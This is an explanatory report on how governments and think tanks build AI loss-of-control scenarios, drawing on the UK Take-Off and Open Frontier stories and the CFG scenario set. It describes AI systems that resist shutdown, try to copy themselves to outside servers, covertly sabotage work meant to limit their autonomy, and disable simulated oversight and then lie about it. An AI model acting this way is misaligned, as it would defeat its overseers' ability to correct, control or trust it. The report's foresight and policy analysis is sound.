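# Scenarios of AI Getting Out of Control: How They Are Built, Judged and Used to Find Obstacles to Trust in Digital Systems

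## What an AI scenario is and why public bodies write them

An AI scenario is a structured, internally consistent story about how artificial intelligence could develop, written to test plans rather than to predict. Governments, international organisations and research institutes have published many of these scenarios since 2022. Most are set in or around 2030, and in several the outcome depends on whether people keep control of the technology.

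Take-Off, one of five stories in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), has the typical form of an AI scenario, but its content is extreme. From 2029 the leading AI systems outperform human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The United States controls access to them, China is close behind, and the race takes priority over safety. During training the leading system has acquired goals that its developers never intended, including resisting human control, and its operators do not know. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but each incident looks isolated and each fix seems to work. By then the system controls critical systems, and the people who formally approve its recommendations struggle to understand them.

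British officials wrote this scenario alongside four others. They do not claim that it will happen, and estimating likelihood was outside the scope of their work. In one of the other scenarios, Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and AI causes less disruption than people expected. The officials want colleagues in other departments to check whether their policies would still work in each of the five.

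### What counts as a scenario

In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2019) reviewed more than 400 full and partial definitions of the term. They found much more agreement than scholars' decades of complaints about muddled definitions suggest. In their synthesis, a scenario is a possible and plausible story about the future and the outside forces at work in it. It belongs to a set of scenarios prepared systematically as meaningful alternatives to one another.

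That last condition excludes some well-known work. In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 looks like", a single detailed timeline of AI progress. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, drew on it for its own scenario project but noted that the timeline differs from sets with several branches. Most people would call it a scenario, but it does not quite meet Spaniol and Rowland's definition.

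A forecast states what will happen, usually with a probability or a date. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked 339 experts for forecasts, and the median expert expected AI to account for 7% of American electricity use by 2030. In 2031 anyone will be able to compare that forecast with the actual figure. The scenario Take-Off can't be checked this way. If 2030 passes without a system escaping control, the scenario will not have been wrong, because it was not a prediction. This is a weakness, since a scenario can be useless without ever being refuted. The only fair test is whether it improved somebody's plans.

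Risk assessors start with a named hazard and judge how likely it is, how bad it would be and how good the evidence is. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, lists loss of control as one of four risks that need to be assessed this way. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) did part of such an assessment in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They graded 19 experimental studies of properties such as strategic deception and rated the evidence "weakly plausible", which describes its strength and direction, not a probability. A scenario writer instead supposes that the hazard has arrived and asks who still has a job, who holds power and what a ministry could still do.

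In a role-play exercise, people take the parts of ministers, generals or company heads and make decisions move by move, so nobody knows the ending beforehand. A scenario, by contrast, has a fixed sequence of events. Organisers often use the two together, since an exercise needs an opening situation and a scenario can provide one.

### From nuclear war to government foresight units

The word "scenario" comes from the Italian commedia dell'arte, where it meant a document containing the plot and backstage instructions for scene changes and technical devices. Herman Kahn brought the term into planning in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military, where he wrote hypothetical stories about how a nuclear war might begin and escalate. Spaniol and Rowland repeat an account that the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the name because Hollywood's newer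 word, "screenplay", did not sound dignified enough. Kahn reportedly liked it because it emphasised making up a story rather than forecasting.

The French government and the US military also took up scenario planning in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, 2026). Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell, described intuitive logics, which became the most widespread approach. In this approach, a group reasons together about how outside forces might combine, rather than running a computer simulation as other planners would.

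Public administrations later took up scenario writing too, sometimes reluctantly. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study by González and Heracleous of one such case at NASA. In 2005 the new director of the Johnson Space Center asked for a twenty-year strategy. A team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios, including one in which the centre became an "integrator" that linked NASA with private companies and foreign partners. Many leaders thought private human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they rejected all three scenarios and wrote their own, which kept the familiar assumptions. The integrator idea later returned in alliances, partnerships with industry and a new post of chief technologist. An insider with more than three decades at NASA led the study, so it is a participant's account, but its case that the scenarios were valuable because they started a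 debate is believable.

Many governments now have permanent staff for this. Britain's Government Office for Science has a foresight team that trains other departments, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a Government Foresight Community. Finland's parliament has a Committee for the Future. Media Evolution's *Facilitating Decision-making and Governance* recounts that in 2021 the committee took evidence from GPT-3, an early language model, on subjects such as the causes of poverty.

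### Possible, plausible, probable and preferred

Foresight practitioners sort futures into four types that people tend not to distinguish in everyday speech. A possible future is one that nothing rules out, such as every country stopping its use of AI next month. A plausible future is one that could reasonably happen given what people know today, although authors define and test plausibility in different ways. A probable future is one that somebody judges likely. A preferred future is one that somebody wants, so it depends on who is asked.

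A scenario can be plausible without being probable or preferred. Its authors consider Take-Off plausible, but they give it no probability, and hardly anyone would prefer it. Scenario traditions also differ in the kind of future they aim to describe. Intuitive logics aims at plausible futures, the French school of *la prospective* at preferred ones, and probabilistic modified trends at probable ones. When two sets of AI scenarios seem to contradict each other, it is therefore worth first checking whether they aim to describe the same kind of future.

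### Why AI invites scenarios, and the case for numbers

The Government Office for Science says it writes scenarios because of deep uncertainty, in which not all the possible outcomes are known. Someone rolling a die, by contrast, does not know the result but knows the six possible outcomes. The office adds that more data or calculation cannot resolve deep uncertainty.

AI fits the description rather well. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, used information up to October 2025 and could not rule out any of four paths: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Its range ran from a plateau at roughly the level of the day to systems that broadly surpass people. Eight months later, the British team set its slowest outcome for 2030 at systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026. The later date explains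 part of the gap, since AI had advanced in the meantime. But the British team also left out a halt at the level of its own day, which reflects a different judgement about the future. Experts disagree more sharply about the other end of the range. Some find human extinction through loss of control plausible, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records, while others hold that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

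Not everyone accepts that this is a reason to withhold probabilities. Murphy and colleagues, who include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his research on forecasting, object that public debate about AI is full of bold claims that rarely end in a precise forecast that could turn out false. Their panel has gone on to put numbers on the gravest questions. In a survey of May and June 2026, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports, experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years:

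| Pace of AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These median answers do not replace scenarios, because the institute described two worlds and asked for a probability *given* each. An official can learn from the table, but not from Take-Off alone, that experts think the pace of progress changes the danger about fivefold by 2050.

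Putting a probability on the scenarios themselves is harder, as the same panel shows. It asked experts what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, pick slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match for reality. The average expert expected 23% to pick rapid and 28% to pick slow, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The institute also presented the 23% as the chance of rapid progress, and a critic objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). The critic is right that these are different quantities, because a forecaster who is certain of moderate progress may still expect a fifth of the panelists to pick rapid.

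There are two further obstacles to giving scenarios probabilities. The British scenarios overlap, and their authors expect the real future to mix elements of all five, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. Adding detail also makes a scenario less likely. If a scenario depends on six independent events, each with a 50% chance, its probability is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%, and a reader who saw that number might dismiss a useful scenario.

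It seems most defensible to give probabilities for a scenario's main ingredients but not for the scenario as a whole. An official deciding how much to spend on preparing for the Take-Off scenario needs some idea of how likely its main ingredients are, and without one may treat the five scenarios as equally likely. The British report also makes a judgement of this kind when it lists among its key findings that AI systems will "likely" operate even more autonomously by 2030.

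### Loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop an AI system. Official definitions differ in how severe the loss must be. The EU's Code of Practice, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term only where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A model that its operator could not reliably shut down for one afternoon might meet the EU definition but would fall far short of the report's.

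People can lose control of AI in two ways. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a passive form, in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer oversee them, because the system's decisions are too opaque, complex or fast, or because nobody has a reason to check them. For example, a small firm might let an AI system decide which invoices to pay. In the first month, the bookkeeper checks every one. Two years later, the bookkeeper has left, nobody remembers the old rules, and switching the system off would leave suppliers unpaid. The firm has lost control without the system ever resisting it. There is some evidence for one part of this process, the loss of skills needed for oversight. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it.

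In the active form, the AI system behaves in ways that evade or resist oversight. For example, an email assistant whose owner tells it to stop writing to a shop might continue from a second account and delete the replies. Researchers have produced crude examples in the laboratory, where models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then gave false accounts of what they had done. The experiment shows that such behaviour can occur, but it is weak evidence of how often it would occur without so strong a prompt.

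Active loss of control usually involves a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues aims other than those its developers or operators intend. Misalignment and loss of control are still separate ideas. Uuk and colleagues point out that a system that robustly pursues its developers' aims stays under their control, but a misaligned one may too if the safeguards are good enough. A person could also deliberately build or instruct a system to escape oversight.

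Researchers have focused mostly on active, unintended loss of control, and Uuk and colleagues leave passive loss of control out of their assessment. This is a gap, because passive loss of control can happen without a superhuman machine, as people gradually come to rely on AI for convenience. In Take-Off, the two reinforce each other. People approve recommendations they barely understand, which gives the misaligned system more room to act.

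### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it. A parent who asks a chatbot for the right dose of a child's medicine, and gives that dose, trusts the chatbot. The chatbot is trustworthy only if it gets doses right consistently, however confident the parent is.

People can trust an AI system more or less than it deserves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in which participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. They were less likely to correct the errors when a correction took extra effort, or when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI. They trusted the system too much. The opposite error is to refuse a well-tested system that would have helped.

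People may also use AI widely without trusting it. In the British team's Take-Off scenario, which scores 1 for security and 4 for adoption on five-point scales, crowds protest against AI, but economic pressure and the arms race spread it anyway. Distrust can also extend beyond AI. The OECD's *AI's potential futures* warns that cyberattacks using AI could "undermine trust in digital systems" generally, which would include a bank's website or a tax portal with no AI in it.

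### Who publishes AI scenarios, and for what

The British scenarios are designed to test policy. They are "policy-off", meaning that the UK government takes no new action in them, so officials can add their own policy and see what changes. It is therefore a mistake to quote Take-Off as the British government's expectation, because the scenario is not a prediction and leaves out any new response by ministers. The first set was written in 2023 and published in 2025 in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which also included findings on how members of the public saw the stories.

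The OECD paper has the more modest aim of giving governments a baseline. Hobbs and colleagues focus on what AI systems will be able to do, across nine abilities ranging from language to robotics, and leave each government to work out the consequences. They don't assign probabilities either.

CFG's *The future of AI* is written for decision-makers, especially policymakers, with particular attention to Europe. It contains five scenarios with two endings each. In one, AI progress plateaus, leading either to a calm period of cheap, useful tools or to a wave of cybercrime using freely available models. A recurring concern is that power will concentrate among the companies that control AI models, chips and data centres, at the expense of the economic security of other countries and the EU in particular. Other scenarios are written for businesses, such as the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures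 for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), which considers how AI and the supply of talent could affect corporate strategy and investment.

Media Evolution, a community-owned non-profit in Malmö, Sweden, wants to help people imagine possible futures with AI. Its *AI and Sustainable Futures*, from 2022, introduces a book based on six workshops and describes it as a prompt for readers, explicitly not a research report. The participants were mostly professionals and researchers, and only one workshop was open to the public, so the stories don't represent the views of citizens in general. In one story, set in 2042, AI is a trusted adviser whose advice appears in speech bubbles in the air and vanishes once read. The book openly states the assumptions behind such stories, including that humans will still be in charge and that people will trust AI, both of which the British team lists among its uncertainties.

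## Choosing the uncertainties and combining them into a set

Before writing any stories, a group must choose which questions to leave open and which to treat as settled. This choice determines much of what readers can learn from the set. Most groups work in roughly the same order. They first choose the question the scenarios will address, the audience and the end date. Next, they list the forces that could change the answer, keep those that are both important and uncertain, and define how each could turn out. They then combine the outcomes, discard inconsistent combinations, choose a few of the rest, and write and review the stories.

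### The question and the drivers

*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the manual for this work from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), begins with a "scoping question". A team that studies the future of the car, rather than of transport or mobility, will probably miss people switching to other ways of getting around. The Dutch public health institute RIVM tells scenario writers to fix the geographical scale, from local to global, and the time horizon. The British AI scenarios cover events around the world but follow their consequences mainly for the UK.

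GO-Science advises setting scenarios at least five years ahead, and usually ten to twenty. Its own AI scenarios, published in June 2026, stop in 2030, less than five years later. The speed of AI development is a reasonable justification for this, and each scenario includes a short outlook to 2040, but these outlooks will be of limited help to a department planning a power station.

*Instant Scenarios*, an undated OECD blog post by two officials, describes a quick version of these first steps. The officials defined the purpose, then separated their own organisation from its partners and from outside factors such as elections. They wanted to test how they would act in a world they had not chosen, which is also why the British scenarios leave out new government action. These steps took about half their time, and they had an AI system write the stories. Their view that such systems cannot do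 research or analysis is out of date, but they also thought that people learn from building scenarios themselves, which still seems right.

A driver is a current or emerging trend that is likely to shape the subject. GO-Science asks workshop participants to include a direction when they write each driver, for example "sustained economic growth in China" rather than "the economy". They then place the drivers on a chart of importance against certainty. Drivers that are important and certain need action now. Those that are important but uncertain are called critical uncertainties, and they are what the scenarios vary. The group monitors drivers that are unimportant but uncertain and sets the rest aside. *Creative Approach 2x2 Scenarios*, a United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) guide, warns against rating a driver as certain merely because it fits the current trend.

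Drivers that are important but fairly certain can go into the scenarios as background. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the set written in 2023, assumed four such drivers in every scenario: the leading models improve, a few companies stay at or near the front, AI worsens existing harms such as disinformation, and machine learning spreads further through online services.

Two competent teams can classify the same driver differently. The British scenarios treat the adoption of AI and its effect on jobs as critical uncertainties. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* considered both but dropped them as "downstream", because they largely follow from other factors, such as what AI systems can do. It dropped public backlash as "upstream", because it matters mainly through its effect on other factors, such as the chance of an international agreement. As a result,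 none of the Centre's combinations depends directly on whether the public accepts AI. Both approaches are defensible, but a labour ministry will get more from the British set.

Users can also change which drivers they treat as uncertain after the scenarios are written. According to the Government Office for Science, when Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios, it took advanced AI as given and asked how the health system would deploy and govern it. "Global cooperation" then became partly a question of whether the UK builds or buys its AI. The department kept three of the five scenarios and dropped the two in which progress slows. That suits its question, but it can't use the remaining three to test how a plan that relies on AI improving quickly would fare if progress slowed.

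### Defining the ends of an axis

The team next turns each critical uncertainty into an axis, a line between two extreme but plausible outcomes. An axis should measure one thing, but UNDP's example, the pace of AI adoption, combines speed with fairness. It runs from "rapid, equitable adoption" to "slow, uneven adoption", which leaves no place for adoption that is rapid but uneven. That is what happens in the British scenario Transformation Economy, where faster adopters pull ahead and inequality deepens.

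The British axes of 2023 had the same fault. The high end of the "use" axis combined AI being part of daily life with positive public sentiment, so the axis could not represent heavy use of an unpopular technology. Peer reviewers also criticised "use" for covering the effect on jobs. For 2026 the team made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty.

The team must also decide how many positions an axis has. The Centre for Future Generations allows only yes or no, with a written threshold. It counts a developer as a clear front-runner if that developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors, and it counts an international safety agreement only if it binds at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China. Anyone can check later whether a threshold was met, but leads of eleven and thirteen months get opposite answers even though they hardly differ. The British five-point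 scale of 2026 avoids that problem but is vaguer, because it defines only 1 and 5 and readers have to guess what separates a 3 from a 4.

### Two axes or many

The simplest way to combine uncertainties is the two-axis grid. A team picks two uncertainties, draws them as crossing axes and writes one story for each of the four corners. GO-Science used it for a project on how British society might reach net zero emissions, with economic growth and technical progress on one axis and social cohesion and trust in institutions on the other. Eight to twelve people can build a grid in a workshop of four or five hours, and everyone can easily see how the stories differ. The method remains standard. UNDP's *Foresight for Strategic Planning Toolkit* (2026) teaches it alongside one other technique.

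A grid with two axes leaves out all the other uncertainties. The arts and research network FoAM notes in *2x2 Uncertainty* that the grid tends to produce exaggerated versions of the present. It can also hide differences between scenarios. Suppose the British team had used only capability and security in 2026. Augmented Growth scores 3 and 5 on these, and Transformation Economy scores 3 and 4, so they would be almost in the same place on the grid. Yet unemployment stays stable in the first and reaches recession levels in the second.

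Morphological analysis handles more factors by listing all combinations of their outcomes and removing those that do not fit together. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) treats typologies, which usually have two dimensions, as small models of the same kind. The number of combinations is the product of the number of outcomes for each factor, so *n* factors with two outcomes each give 2ⁿ combinations. Because nobody can examine hundreds of thousands of combinations, analysts check whether each pair of outcomes from different factors can coexist. For *n* two-outcome factors, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of factors, and each pair needs four judgements.

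| Factors | Outcomes for each | Combinations | Pairwise judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 32 | 40 |
| 9 | 2 | 512 | 144 |
| 7 | 6 | 279,936 | 756 |

When each axis has two ends, judging that an end of one axis is incompatible with an end of another removes a quarter of all combinations. But with only five axes, the pairwise test takes more judgements than there are combinations to read, so it mostly helps by making the checking systematic. It saves work on larger problems, where Ritchey reports that it typically cuts the number of combinations by 90% or even 99%.

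He accepts three reasons for ruling out a pair of outcomes: they contradict each other logically, they are highly implausible together in practice, or the analysts exclude them on normative grounds, which he says they must do with care and label clearly. The pairwise test misses cases where three outcomes clash even though any two of them are compatible.

The grid is good enough for a team with one afternoon and two uncertainties that plainly matter most. Morphological analysis takes more time, and GO-Science advises using an expert facilitator. It seems the better choice for loss of control, which depends on at least three uncertainties: what AI systems can do, how well safeguards work and how much autonomy people give them. It can also produce odd combinations that nobody would have thought of.

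### The British sets: 32 combinations, then 13, then five

In 2023 the British team collected 27 smaller uncertainties from research and workshops and grouped them into five. Each got an axis with two ends, which the authors call unrealistically binary but necessary at this stage. That made 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team then tested every outcome against every other, with experts' help. The experts thought that low global cooperation went best with less safe AI and with high capability. They matched high cooperation with controlled access, safer AI and wider use. The test eliminated 19 combinations as implausible or incoherent and left 13, and experts voted to help pick the final five. Only then did the team bring back intermediate values, as the scores published by GO-Science show. The second column gives the 2026 scenario that took over each story's themes:

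| 2023 scenario | Taken up in 2026 by | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

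The scenario AI Disrupts the Workforce combines the safest AI with the least cooperation, which goes against the pattern the experts found most coherent. It rightly passed the test, which should remove impossible combinations but keep unusual ones.

The team did not start from scratch in 2026. It reviewed the five uncertainties, kept them with some adjustments, added the sixth and rewrote the evidence and the stories. Starting again would have meant 64 combinations of extremes, or 15,625 using all five points of the scale. Four of the new scenarios descend from old ones, and the team added Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities. These are the scores in the section headings of the Government Office for Science's report:

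| 2026 scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score can be bad. For example, a 5 for labour displacement means that AI replaces large numbers of workers. The two tables are not directly comparable because the scale is relative to the state of AI at the time of writing. A 1 for capability in 2026 describes much stronger systems than a 1 did in 2023.

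Reading down the columns shows what a set leaves out. In the 2023 set, no scenario scored above 3 for global cooperation, so officials could not use it to test a policy that depends on close cooperation. The 2026 set fills that gap with Augmented Growth, which scores 5, but it has a new one. None of its scenarios combines very capable AI with low adoption, although the authors accept that this could happen, for instance if access is restricted or there are legal barriers.

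The 2023 set did have such a case, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use. The team merged it into Take-Off because it overlapped with Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge. Both old scenarios involved misaligned systems, but their scores differed by four points on access, three on safety and three on use. The merger makes sense for storytelling, but anyone who wants to test a plan against powerful AI that people refuse to use will now have to write that scenario themselves.

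The 2026 report also scores the Slow Burn scenario inconsistently. Access is 3 in the scenario's heading but 2 in an annex comparing the two editions, and security is 4 in the heading but about 5 in the written description of the scenario's chart. These differences don't change the story, but they are a reason to read the accompanying text before putting the scores into a spreadsheet.

### The Centre for Future Generations: 512 combinations, then ten endings

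The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 parameters that could change large decisions, such as where to invest billions or what to put in an international agreement. (It promises the full list, but names only 22.) It then kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another as causes. Each is a yes-or-no question:

- Can AI agents reliably do economically useful work?
- Can AI speed up AI research at least threefold?
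- Do the safeguards in closed models and biological design tools, which the Centre calls guardrails, prevent large-scale misuse?
- Is there a method that keeps AI systems to their developers' goals even when people can no longer judge the systems' work ("scalable alignment")?
- Is the American lead over China narrow?
- Is one developer clearly ahead?
- Are there powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run?
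- Are the US and Chinese governments in an escalating race?
- Is there a binding multilateral agreement on AI safety?

Nine such questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The Centre looked at pairs and triplets of answers and published four rules for removing combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to decisions.

| Combination removed, as the notation has it | Centre's reason |
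|---|---|
| No automated AI research, no scalable alignment | Less capable systems make alignment a less critical concern |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no agreement | Both leads cannot hold at once without an agreement |
| Powerful open-weight models, guardrails insufficient | Cases with misuse are more relevant to policy |
| Escalating US–China race, no automated AI research | States would not race without fast-growing research gains |

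The Centre does not say how many combinations these rules remove, but the count is easy to work out. The first and last rules involve three questions: research, alignment and the race. Of the eight ways to answer them, the rules strike out three and leave five. The second rule strikes out one of eight answers to another three questions, and the third strikes out one of four answers to a further two. No question belongs to more than one of these groups, and no rule mentions economically useful agents, so the fractions multiply:

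512 × 5/8 × 7/8 × 3/4 = 210

The published rules therefore remove 302 combinations, or 59%. By coincidence, the British test removed the same share, 19 of 32. The team then used its judgement to reduce the remaining 210 combinations to about ten storylines. It grouped similar combinations, asked which clusters were "must-have", and merged variations that did not change the decisions at stake. The Centre is open about this and does not claim that others could replicate the process exactly. Still, the formal part of the method determined less of the final set than a reader might assume, and another team could start from the same 210 combinations and arrive at different storylines.

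Some of the rules are also debatable. For example, governments may spend heavily on a race because they expect fast-growing research gains, well before anyone has achieved them. Taken literally, the first rule removes every world with neither automated research nor a reliable alignment method, which roughly describes the real world when the Centre was writing. The team presumably meant only that it did not need to track alignment in worlds without automated research.

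The Centre also defines a narrow US lead in two incompatible ways. In its list of parameters, the lead is narrow if the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, but in its explanation of the second rule, the lead is narrow if it is at least a year. Suppose an American company is eighteen months ahead of everybody and there is no international agreement. The rule keeps this case under the first definition but excludes it under the second, although nothing about the case is contradictory.

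The rule makes sense only with the first definition, because an American company that is a year ahead of all its competitors must be at least a year ahead of its Chinese one. Even so, the rule may exclude too many combinations. If a Chinese company leads by a year, the American lead is below zero, and so arguably less than a year. The rule is also an example of why checking answers in pairs is not always enough. Under an agreement, an international consortium could be far ahead of American and Chinese developers who are about level with each other, so the two answers conflict only when the third is "no agreement".

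The other error concerns open-weight models. The Centre explains that it left out worlds with powerful open models and *no* large-scale misuse to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because such worlds are unlikely. In Ritchey's terms this is close to a normative exclusion, and the Centre labels it properly. But the notation beside the explanation removes open models combined with insufficient guardrails, which seems to be the case that the text keeps. The total is 210 either way, since each version removes one answer in four, but the remaining worlds are different. The team evidently followed its text, because in one of the finished stories criminals use freely available models to carry out a wave of cyberattacks.

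Ritchey lists "garbage detection" among the method's benefits, because poorly defined concepts show up when analysts check them against one another. This only helps if someone does the checking with the written definitions at hand. The Centre deserves credit for publishing enough detail for outsiders to do this.

The writers drafted each story year by year. Stories with the same early years shared text up to the event that separated them. This produced five scenarios with two endings each, and these ten storylines differed slightly from the ten that came out of the sorting. In the first draft of the Arms Race scenario, for example, competition between states led to acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that countries might instead settle into a long, tense standoff, and the Centre kept both outcomes as endings. It also rewrote an ending of its Takeoff scenario after the Chinese company DeepSeek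 and others released competitive open-weight models.

The team also assumed that the computing power used for the largest training run would at first grow 2.5-fold a year in the slowest scenario and 3.5-fold in the fastest. It chose these rates to match the stories, so they help readers compare the scenarios but are not evidence for any of them.

### Who is in the room

Because so much is left to judgement, it matters whose judgement is used. GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts from industry, academia and government for the 2023 scenarios and a companion paper on risks. It worked fast to be ready for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, and warns that it may have missed some evidence or perspectives. For the 2026 edition, 13 departments and agencies took part in workshops, and GO-Science thanks 16 outside experts by name, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind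 and Francesca Rossi of IBM.

The Centre for Future Generations deliberately excluded anyone with a direct industry affiliation. It reports a group of 20 people from academia, civil society and government, though its appendix names 18, three of them its own senior fellows. People inside AI companies may know what unreleased systems can do, but their employers have a commercial interest in which futures governments prepare for. The Centre reduced this trade-off by including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who wrote the timeline it had drawn on.

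Neither list of names includes anyone from a trade union, even though labour displacement is one of the six British uncertainties. Members of the public discussed the 2023 scenarios, but only after the team had chosen the uncertainties and built the five stories around them.

The lists also share contributors. Hamish Hobbs and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh advised both the Centre and the British team of 2026, and Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, another of the Centre's contributors, wrote the OECD working paper on AI trajectories with colleagues. The Centre also took the British team's use of morphological analysis as support for its own choice of method. Agreement among these sets is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement among sets developed independently.

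In the Delphi method, as GO-Science teaches it, a panel of about 12 to 16 experts answers questionnaires anonymously over several rounds. In the first round, each expert names around ten issues. In the second, they choose the ten most important from the combined list, and in the third they rank the leading ones. Anonymity keeps a panellist's reputation from swaying the others, and the open first round lets the panel raise issues the organisers had not thought of.

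The Centre calls its process Delphi-inspired, which is fair because it borrowed only part of the Delphi method. Its experts commented in writing on drafts, answered questions in their own fields (biosecurity specialists, for example, on biological weapons) and debated online. This works well for finding mistakes in a scenario but less well for discovering a missing uncertainty, because the experts were reacting to scenarios that the Centre had already built around its own nine questions.

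The British vote of 2023 had a different weakness. Experts who vote for the combinations they find most interesting can still choose five that resemble one another, because variety is a property of the whole set. A team can guard against this by scoring the winning combinations before anyone starts writing and replacing one if a column of scores has no high values or no low values.

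## Writing a scenario in which control over AI is lost

A scenario's scores leave most of its story undecided. Take-Off scores 1 for security, which could mean a system that hides its aims, a wave of sabotage by criminals or a string of ordinary breakdowns. The writer has to decide which of these happens and make each step lead believably to the next.

### What the story has to specify

Anyone writing a scenario in which control over AI is lost has to specify which system is involved, what it can reach, why it acts against its operators' wishes, why nobody stops it, and whether people can get control back.

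Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offer three useful terms for what a system can reach. The deployment context is the system's job and where it does it. Affordances are the things around it that it could use to affect the world, and permissions are what it may do with them. For an AI assistant that schedules operations in a hospital, the patient database is an affordance, and the right to change entries without a nurse's approval is a permission. An assistant with that permission could wrongly delete a patient's operation from the list, whereas one without it could only suggest the change.

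The system may act against its operators' wishes because it is misaligned or because it malfunctions. The Government Office for Science warns that people could lose control through malfunctions in systems that run critical infrastructure, but its scenarios concentrate on misalignment and gradual delegation. Malfunction appears only as one cause among several in Open Frontier, so a department responsible for the power grid may need to write its own scenario about a malfunction.

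### Hidden aims in a race: Take-Off

The Government Office for Science suggests two ways a system like the one in Take-Off can acquire its hidden goals in training. A system rewarded for results may learn harmful methods of getting them, and it may also imitate harmful patterns in its training data. AI systems then take over much of AI research, and progress accelerates.

People give such a system power because of the race between the United States and China. The leading American companies have joined a public-private partnership, and China has nationalised its AI sector. States fear that even a small lead could leave a rival blind and defenceless in a cyberwar, so another six months of testing seems to mean losing the race. Once the AI is in charge of critical systems, it covertly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy, and its reasoning has become too opaque for anyone to verify.

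Secrecy probably makes this worse, although the British authors do not say so. The partnership gives close allies limited access to its best systems only after several months, and the public has to wait several months more. This keeps the technology from criminals, but also means few outsiders can examine it. The same problem arises in CFG's story Unstable pause, where an American-Chinese agreement keeps the strongest models from the public. Outside safety researchers therefore have to test their ideas on older models, which may not be sophisticated enough to hide anything.

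In Take-Off, no catastrophe has happened by 2030. Its outlook to 2040 contains the worst possibilities, including attacks on infrastructure, manipulation of powerful people and, at the extreme, a threat to human existence.

This makes the story harder to use in a workshop, because participants know something that nobody in the story knows. Officials in the story have only the leaked memo and the seemingly isolated incidents, and they would see much the same if the system were sound apart from a few bugs. A facilitator who wants to test how people decide on such evidence should hand out the memo and the incidents but withhold the explanation.

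### Rogue open models after a slowdown: Open Frontier

The systems that escape control in Open Frontier are much less capable. International conflict disrupts the supply of computing power, and progress slows after 2028. Businesses find that cheap open-weight models are good enough for most purposes. The leading developers lose value, and cuts in investment hold back safety research. By 2030, the open models are not far behind the closed ones, and Chinese systems are the default outside the United States and Europe.

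Anyone can inspect an open model, which helps researchers find its faults, but anyone can also retrain it to remove its safeguards, and nobody can monitor all the copies. Operators occasionally lose control of a system through misalignment, sabotage or a failure that spreads from one AI agent to others. Some of these rogue systems coordinate vast numbers of copies, gather resources, evade shutdown and become more capable.

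In Take-Off, one partnership could in principle switch off the leading system if its members saw the need. Nobody has that power in Open Frontier, where the copies may be running in many countries and Western regulation has little effect on the leading Chinese systems.

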